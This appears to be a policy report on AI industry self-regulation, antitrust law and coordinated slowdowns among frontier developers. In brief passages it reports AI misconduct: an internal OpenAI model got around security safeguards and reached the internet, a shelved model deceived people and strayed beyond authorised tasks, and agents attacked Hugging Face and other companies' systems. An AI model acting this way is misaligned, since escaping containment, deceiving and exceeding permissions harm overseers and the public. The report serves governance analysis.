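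AI companies would find this model hard to copy because they compete with each other. In 1979 most nuclear companies were local monopolies, so an engineer who learned how another company ran its reactor could not use that knowledge to take its customers. An OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn a lot that would help OpenAI compete. SAFA would therefore need inspectors from outside the competing companies, and few such people have worked on frontier models. INPO's secrecy would also be a problem. It encourages plant staff to be frank, but a grade that only chief executives could see would do little to reassure a public that distrusts AI companies.

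### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry also began to regulate itself after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. They assessed their own progress, and the association did not publicly identify or punish companies that fell behind.

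King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants, owned by some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They took the emissions that plants must report to the federal government, weighted them by toxicity, and calculated whether each plant polluted more or less than expected for its size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

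This doesn't prove that the programme made anything worse, because companies with difficult pollution problems may have been keener to join and slower to improve. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from these differences in who joined. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, using factors that made a company more likely to join but should not have affected a plant's pollution in any other way. Joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants whose owners stayed out. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

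The method works only if those factors had no other influence on pollution, which nobody can fully prove. But two studies with different methods found no sign that Responsible Care reduced pollution. Members may have felt less pressure to cut pollution because the programme already gave them a better reputation. This is free-riding, since careless members shared in the good name that careful members worked to earn.

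The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, also from 2013, they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. The results probably differ because an explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its equipment, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people who live nearby. A company that already wants to avoid accidents can benefit from a shared code that explains how.

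If AI is similar, SAFA could help with problems that hurt the developer, even without penalties. Agents that break into other companies' computers bring lawsuits and bad publicity, so developers have good reason to adopt a better way to contain them. SAFA would probably achieve less against harms that nobody can trace to one company.

In the 2000s the chemical association began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, at headquarters and at a sample of plants, and to renew the certificate every three years. It also began to publish data on individual members' performance. Companies could no longer simply give themselves a good score. The auditors certified that a company had procedures for controlling pollution, but a company with excellent procedures can still pollute a lot. The two pollution studies used data from before this change, so they don't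 show whether certification helped.

Who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they visited reduced their pollution.

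Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. SAFA could collect fees from its members, assign the auditors itself and occasionally have a second team repeat an audit. It could do all this without a new law, and this is probably the easiest lesson to apply from other industries.

### Checking SAFA against the record

Six conditions seem to explain most of the difference between these programmes:

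| Condition | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules is costly | Yes, a firm can lose its business | Yes, through insurance and pressure from peers | No | Undecided |
| A company can't escape the rules by staying out | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders inspect members | Yes | Yes | No | Planned |
| A government agency backs the body | Yes, the SEC | Yes, the NRC | No | No |
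| Members pay for each other's failures | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Members agree on what good practice is | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Not yet |

Three industries are a small sample, and a condition can matter more in one than in another. Chemical companies also had to obey federal pollution laws, but no agency made them follow the Responsible Care codes. Still, SAFA clearly meets none of the six conditions today, and the reported plan includes only one of them, outside inspection.

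Before the launch, its founders could strengthen SAFA by signing contracts that let it publish a failed audit over the developer's objection, or by charging a large deposit that a company would lose if it broke the rules. But contractual penalties bind only the companies that sign, and a company that expected to break the rules could stay out. Large customers or insurers could make membership more valuable by requiring it, but a coordinated refusal to deal with non-members would raise questions of competition law.

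California's SB 53 partly substitutes for a federal regulator because it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A company that wrote SAFA's standards into its framework would be legally required to meet them. Although the fines are small for such companies, and a company could later remove the standards, SAFA would gain some legal support without waiting for Congress.

Getting every developer to join is harder. INPO could include every American operator because there were few of them and each needed a licence. Chinese developers have no obvious reason to submit to a body that three American competitors created, and it is unclear whether all American developers would join. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies, including Meta, Nvidia and xAI, are to meet regularly under the White House accord to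 set standards and best practices. If those meetings, SAFA and the Frontier Model Forum each produced standards, a company could follow the least demanding set.

AI companies share some of the damage when one of them fails, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face, but a rival can also gain from an accident if customers switch to it. No law like the Price-Anderson Act requires AI companies to help pay for one another's accidents. SAFA's members could agree to pay into a common fund for victims, which would give each of them a stronger reason to vote for strict inspections.

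Testers also disagree about how to measure a model's safety. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own methods when they tested each other's models. INPO's inspectors could draw on decades of experience with similar machines to recognise a well-run plant, while a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier one had. SAFA would have to revise its tests constantly and could easily certify a model that is safe only by last year's standards.

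### Critics and defenders

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it, according to Stan. An analyst at the research firm Gartner gave the usual reason, 葉 reports, which is that a company must put its shareholders first, so only an outside regulator can balance their interests against the public's. After the White House accord, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further and called for legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that drives developers to take risks, Duball reports.

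Evidence from the chemical industry supports these critics in cases where outsiders suffer most of the harm. The nuclear case is harder for them to explain, since shareholder-owned companies accepted strict inspections from their own institute. The companies did so because an accident anywhere could have ruined them all and because a regulator was watching. Gates and Clegg are therefore right about self-regulation on its own, but a private body can still be useful alongside public authority.

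Other critics worry about who would write the rules. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Axios points out that start-ups and open-source developers would find the process much harder. A strategist quoted by 葉 expects the members of such a body to dominate its working groups and write standards that suit them. SAFA could reduce this danger by giving people from outside the industry a majority on its board and charging small developers less. Nothing in the reports suggests that the founders have decided to do either.

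A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum gave another reason for scepticism, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation that may not solve the problem (quoted in 李). The 2023 White House commitments are a reason to take this concern seriously, since more than three years later no federal law has replaced them.

Defenders of self-policing reply that outsiders lack the necessary knowledge. President Trump said models are so complex that it is very hard for someone to come in and examine them, and that AI companies should police themselves. He is partly right about the difficulty, which is one reason Hassabis wants to pay testers well. But METR's investigators learned a lot about OpenAI's agents, so outsiders can examine models if a developer lets them in. Trump's argument is a better case for giving inspectors good access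 and enough money than for letting companies inspect themselves.

Speed is a stronger argument. The strategist who expected self-serving standards also told 葉 that an imperfect standard that arrives quickly is better than a perfect one that arrives late, at least for technical matters such as how to identify AI agents. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson called agreement on AI legislation "elusive", according to Duball. So for the next year or so, the only realistic federal alternative to SAFA is probably the White House accord, which has vaguer standards and no body to certify auditors. Even a weak SAFA could improve on the accord alone.

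The founders can also point out that they first asked for government oversight, which companies trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to do. They may have wanted it partly because a federal body would also have bound Meta and other competitors. That is a legitimate reason, because rules that bind only careful companies put them at a disadvantage. If the founders still want public authority behind SAFA, they could commit it in its charter to giving CAISI its test results and accepting federal supervision as soon as Congress or the White House provides it.

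## Does competition law prevent agreements on safety?

Competition law allows most of what AI companies have done together so far. Sharing information about a flaw or agreeing on a test carries little legal risk if the companies do it carefully. An agreement to stop training more capable models is legally very risky in both the United States and the European Union, even if its only purpose is safety. Experts disagree about the legal risk of joint promises not to release models that fail a test.

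### Why courts distrust agreements between competitors

Competing companies have to keep offering lower prices or better products, or their customers leave. If the companies agree to stop, customers have nowhere better to go. Companies often give a respectable reason for such agreements, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether companies are cooperating to make a product safer or to avoid the expense of doing so. In 1969, for example, the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, which had been cooperating on pollution research since the 1950s. It accused them of using that cooperation to delay devices that made exhaust fumes cleaner, and they settled without admitting guilt.

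Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts sort agreements into two groups. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal *per se*, which means that a plaintiff only has to prove that the competitors agreed, and good intentions are no defense. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate section 1, because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone.

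The government can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If a court found that a six-month pause had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each, the loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million.

Congress has softened these rules for joint research and for standards. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government also pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust lawsuit. In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that develop standards, if their procedures are open, balanced and fair.

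Neither protection would help AI companies much. The research protection generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members research on their own, so it wouldn't protect a pause in training. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that it also suits formal contracts better than urgent calls between researchers. The standards protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, and a body that three companies ran by themselves might not qualify.

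In the European Union, Article 101 of the main treaty bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit "technical development". Companies can escape the ban if they prove four things:

- The agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
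- The companies still face competition in a substantial part of the market.

In 2000 the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted the benefits of cleaner air to society as well as buyers' savings on electricity. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the agreement.

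AI companies can learn from both decisions that Europe may let competitors withdraw a harmful product together, but that a shared standard becomes illegal if they also agree not to exceed it.

### Two Supreme Court cases

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that engineers who competed on price would do shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition in their profession was harmful.

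An AI company defending a pause would have to make a similar argument. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts would probably be unsympathetic. They might be more receptive to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because AI's worst risks fall largely on people who aren't the companies' customers.

The engineers' rule was also broad, banning price competition on every project, however simple. A rule against releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons is much narrower, and companies could still compete over everything else. A court could probably accept such a rule without deciding that competition itself is dangerous.

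*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a private standard for electrical wiring, which many American states and cities copied into law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, proposed changing the standard to allow its product. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the standards association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390.

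The steel companies had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court upheld the plastic company's antitrust verdict against them. The Court noted that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Courts tolerate such agreements when experts judge products on their merits and the procedure stops companies with a stake in the result from distorting it. *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) recounts that the plastic conduit later sold widely.

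### Four agreements

| Agreement | Legal risk | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a newly found flaw | Low | Higher if companies add release dates, prices or product plans |
| Adopting a common test | Low | Higher if interested companies control the process |
| Refusing to release models that fail the test | Medium to high | Lower if the test is objective and outsiders run it |
| Pausing training together | High | Lower if a law requires the pause |

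A company that tells its rivals about a new jailbreak does not help them raise prices, and customers get safer products. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said antitrust should not be "a roadblock" to sharing information about cyberattacks. The same reasoning should apply to most flaws in AI models. ProMarket reports plans for an AI information-sharing centre that would cover critical infrastructure.

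The legal risk is that safety discussions may also reveal commercial plans. A researcher who describes a flaw in an unreleased model may also disclose what the model can do and when it will be released. In Europe, a single meeting where competitors exchange commercial plans can be a violation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, the Forum's confidential channel ensures antitrust compliance, and its limits on how members may use a warning should help.

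A shared safety test is a form of standard-setting, which American courts have generally tolerated since 1925. Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, explains that to win in court, a company whose product fails usually has to show that the standards body discriminated against it or acted clearly unreasonably. The European Commission is similarly tolerant of voluntary standards that anyone can help write. The main warning is the *Allied Tube* case. If three companies wrote a test that their own models passed and a cheaper rival's model failed, they would need good evidence that the test measured danger.

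The legal risk rises when companies agree to act on the results. Hovenkamp thinks members of a proper standards body may agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe. But an article in Just Security warns that a plan for several companies to limit early access to their most capable models could resemble an output restraint, which might be illegal per se.

These views are fairly easy to reconcile because Hovenkamp has in mind a product that failed an objective standard, while the limited releases would hold back models whether or not they had failed anything. A joint promise is therefore legally safest if outsiders run the test, the threshold is clear in advance, and a developer can appeal and try again. Asking cloud providers or customers to boycott models without a certificate would be legally very risky. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a company sue after gas suppliers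 refused to serve customers who used its unapproved burner.

A joint pause in training carries the most legal risk. It stops companies from developing products, including some that might be safe. Hovenkamp thinks a bare agreement to pause is unlikely to survive in court. He also doubts that competitors would choose the right pace, because they would tend to choose the most profitable one.

Alaga and Schuett proposed a more careful arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead examines how the legal risk depends on the version:

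- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is small. But Felstead expects a company that pauses alone to achieve little.
- If the companies sign an agreement to pause, a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when they pause, they have a better defence. One company's failed test would still stop another's work, however.
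- If a law requires the pause, companies are obeying the law and not conspiring.

Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies agreed to it. A pause vague enough to be legally safe would probably not reassure anyone.

Europe's exemption looks more promising for a pause than American law does. A catastrophe would hurt customers along with everyone else, so they would share in the benefit of preventing one. The companies would still have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work and that enough competition remained after all the leading developers had stopped, both of which would be hard.

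In *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021), Hua and Belfield examined many kinds of cooperation under European competition law, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. They found conflicts with the law but thought companies could reduce many of them by designing the cooperation carefully. That seems right for audits and shared research. It is less reassuring for a pause, because restricting development is the whole purpose of the agreement.

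### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide, over an alleged agreement to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace on 12 September, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs argue that this was an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

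The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Executives can say publicly that a slowdown would be good without promising one another anything, and American courts dismiss complaints that show only similar behaviour. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described the pressure not to slow down alone. But those employees were asking for government support, and competitors may generally lobby the government together.

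Competitors can have an agreement without signing a document. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war. An AI executive who announces "we will pause if you do" takes a similar risk, though with a much better motive.

The government's approval may not protect the companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves, which gave them political support but not immunity from antitrust law.

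Federal officials can choose not to bring a case. In *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020), O'Keefe studied how national security had influenced such choices. In 1953, President Truman had a criminal investigation of the big oil companies turned into a civil case on security grounds. But the government broke up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s despite objections from the Defense Department. Even if federal officials decline to bring a case, customers and state attorneys general can still sue.

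### US guidance and the proposed safe harbour

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines for American companies on working with competitors. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these included "antitrust safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies would not normally challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said this "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to Berger's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input for Guidance on Business Collaborations*.

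The largest AI companies probably lost less than this suggests. The main safety zone was for companies with no more than 20% of the market between them, and a joint project by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would almost certainly have exceeded that limit. The zone also didn't cover agreements that are illegal per se.

In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover. The FTC listed information and data sharing among its examples. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked specifically for guidance on AI safety. As of 5 December, the agencies do not appear to have published the new guidelines.

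Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity had the same limits, and in 2015 Congress passed a law that exempted certain exchanges of cybersecurity information from antitrust law. Just Security argues that this law doesn't cover current risks from AI.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI on 23 July 2026. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a safe harbour, a defined set of actions that don't count as antitrust violations. Companies could share information and help each other with serious AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks.

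The risks include theft by China and three other countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control. AI that improves itself is covered if it creates a substantial risk of one of these. Copyright disputes, biased decisions and lost jobs are not on the list.

A company that used the safe harbour would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that other purposes played at most an insubstantial part. This could be difficult, because most safety measures also have commercial effects. For instance, when companies stop Chinese rivals from copying their models, they protect their sales as well as the public.

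The bill would require companies to notify the Justice Department in writing before they began a coordinated delay, but they wouldn't need its approval or have to wait for an answer. The department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay seemed likely to increase the overall risk. It would have to keep the notice secret from the public, so customers might never learn why a product was late. That seems a mistake when so many people distrust the companies. The bill would be better if it had the department publish each notice after removing details that could help an attacker.

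*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes the bill as requiring notice before any coordinated action, but the bill requires it only for delays and limits. The bill explicitly states that price-fixing and boycotts remain illegal, but that statement applies only to the exchange of information and assistance. A price-fixer could hardly prove that safety was its only purpose, but extending the statement to delays would still be easy and sensible.

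The legislation tracker PolicyRisk listed no recorded votes on the bill at the end of August. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass an exemption as part of that defense bill instead. Congress does not appear to have passed one by 5 December.

The Trump administration seems to favor some kinds of cooperation much more than others. In April it promised to help companies coordinate against the copying of their models. But after Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption. He said this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that the companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. By October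 the administration was dismissing the requests as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another American official was more open-minded in September, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety projects before judging them. Judging by its headline, the EU antitrust chief thinks competition helps reduce the risk from AI.

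Most antitrust experts on a panel in November wanted guidance from the agencies but no exemption from the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, quotes them anonymously in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another thought the agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all, partly because of the engineers' case. The majority's preference is reasonable for shared tests and warnings, which are probably legal already. Guidance would help much less with a joint pause, because the agencies can't promise that a court will agree with them.

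### The cartel accusation

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times reports that he disputes who should write the rules, who has a say in them and who benefits.

A cartel is normally a group of competitors that agree, secretly or openly, to limit output or raise prices. Writing a common test doesn't fit that description, but a joint slowdown might, even if the companies meant well. Gomez has an interest in the matter, since Cohere competes with these companies for business customers, but his questions are still good ones.

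Standards could shut out smaller developers in several ways. Testing might cost $5 million per model, which Google could easily pay but a start-up might not. Members might share warnings only with each other, leaving everyone else less secure. A standard might also require something that certain companies can't do. For example, a rule that a developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would exclude every open-weight model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

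That last rule might be justified, because people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model for little money. But the rule would also remove a cheap competitor, as the steel companies tried to do with plastic conduit. The standards body would need evidence that the particular models were dangerous, and should let their developers show that another precaution works equally well. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would spare most small developers.

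Defenders of the large companies can point out that Demis Hassabis's proposal included open-source developers, and that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would probably leave out many open-weight developers at first. But those developers could later have to meet standards they had not helped write. Giving them votes from the beginning would answer Gomez much better.

Small companies may also benefit from clearer law. The investment firm a16z (2026), which backs many start-ups, argues that start-ups suffer most from unclear antitrust rules, because they may not be able to afford even a lawsuit they would win. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect companies of any size, so a start-up could exchange warnings with OpenAI, although OpenAI wouldn't have to reply.

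### Real barriers, fear and excuses

The law is a real barrier to a binding joint pause, and possibly to joint limits on releases. For most other safety work, fear of the law seems to be the larger problem. A company's lawyers gain little if a safety project succeeds and get the blame if it leads to a lawsuit, so they have reason to refuse. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say privately that this happens. People who helped develop the bill wrote that article, and private remarks are hard to check, but the incentive is plausible.

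Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified to the same caution. He said members had been careful even about discussing how to identify copying, and had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns. But by April, three members were reportedly sharing information to detect copiers. Antitrust concerns seem to have limited their cooperation without preventing it.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that had been released. The reason for this limit is unclear. A Lawfare article cited by the International Center for Law & Economics suggests that antitrust concerns may discourage companies from testing each other's unreleased models, but commercial secrecy would explain the choice just as well.

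Some critics think the legal argument is mostly a pretext. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports the Senate bill partly because companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent" (quoted in Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

The request for a waiver is not entirely a ruse, given the engineers' case and the subscribers' lawsuit. But companies can do a great deal without one. Each can independently test its models for longer, let auditors publish their findings or delay a release. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that existing law also allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Sam Altman seems to agree, since he said OpenAI didn't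 need to wait for an exemption to begin.

A company that blames antitrust law for its inaction could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge the plan. An answer often takes months, which is too slow for responding to an urgent flaw but acceptable for agreeing on a common test or a shared auditor. Asking would also help show that the company wants to go ahead.

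## Could AI companies agree to slow down together?

In September 2026 the leaders of four of the five largest American developers said that AI development should go more slowly. As of 5 December they do not appear to have agreed on how much more slowly, which models a slowdown would cover, or who would check that companies complied. OpenAI has delayed some of its own work, and Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger from AI.

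### The call of 12 September

Anthropic began with a more modest request. In June 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, asked for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or briefly pause the most advanced work (Quartz, 2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing down, in case anyone ever needed them. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

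In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went beyond asking for the option to slow down and wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

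The second reason rests on a personal forecast, but the first has some outside support. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
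2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it could take alone.

In January, Amodei said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined it, but in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He could think a pause infeasible and still want one in theory, but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with what he said in January. A company planning its own restraint around his January remark would have reason to be less sure of his support.

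Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on social media the same day, agreeing that a slower pace was needed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Altman later said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). OpenAI has also committed to admitting evaluators and giving them offices, access badges and company laptops. Days before Amodei's essay, it had offered to work with other developers with or without government support.

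This is a long way from an agreement. Musk and Hassabis are not publicly known to have promised to delay any particular model.

| Company | Its leader's view of a coordinated slowdown | What it has changed since, as of 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For | Admitted evaluators; delayed training its next model; introduced a 14-day wait |
| OpenAI | For | Promised to admit evaluators; delayed training its most powerful models; shelved one release |
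| Google DeepMind | For | No announced delay; working on the planned standards body |
| SpaceXAI | For | No announced delay |
| Meta | Against | No announced delay |

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company that fears losing ground can make its restraint conditional. OpenAI did this in its 2018 charter, promising that if a careful project came close to building AGI, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of "close", and says OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

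The promise is unusually generous, because OpenAI would have to give up the race just when winning would be worth most. It is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and whether the rival's chances have passed 50%, and it has a strong interest in answering no to both. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not invoked the clause, although by autumn 2026 several companies thought very powerful AI was near.

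Most later clauses work the other way, and allow a company to do less if its rivals do less:

| Document | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 version | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 version | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | DeepMind may not adopt all of its own |
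| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | People could carry out the same attack without Meta's model | The model does not reach Meta's highest risk levels, because it does not "uniquely enable" the attack |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 version | Anthropic believes it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic delays development |

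These clauses have a reasonable basis. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to explain it. But this reasoning is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second uncontrolled model is a second danger. The clauses also let the least careful company set the safety standard for the rest. If one company released a model recklessly, OpenAI could use that to justify relaxing its own rules, and DeepMind could then point to two competitors instead of one.

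OpenAI's clause has the best protection against this. Before relaxing anything, the company must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 version required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. A company that has to announce a relaxation will at least hesitate, and competitors can dispute its account of what they did.

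Anthropic's 2026 condition is harder to interpret. It makes sense to ask more of a leader, because it can wait without falling behind. But if two companies are nearly level, each can believe the other is ahead, and then neither has to delay.

None of the clauses in the table commits a company to slow down if its rivals agree to do the same. A company could, for example, promise to start no training run above a certain size before a certain date, provided that three named rivals accept the same limit. The promise would lapse if an auditor found a breach, so no company would risk being the only one to wait. American states have used this design for a plan to elect the president by national popular vote, which takes effect only when states with a majority of the electoral votes have joined. Competition law makes even a public offer of this kind risky for AI companies.

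### When one company holds back

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 28 September, Reuters, following *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

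This is one of the clearest cases of a leading company holding back a valuable product because of its own safety tests. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since few businesses want an agent that deceives them and OpenAI was already facing lawsuits. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders would need to see both models' results on the same tests to judge how far OpenAI had fixed the faults.

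No rival is publicly known to have postponed a release because OpenAI had. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models on 12 October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Both companies had probably planned these releases long before, so the dates don't show that they were exploiting OpenAI's delay. But customers who wanted a new model that autumn could get one from Meta or Anthropic.

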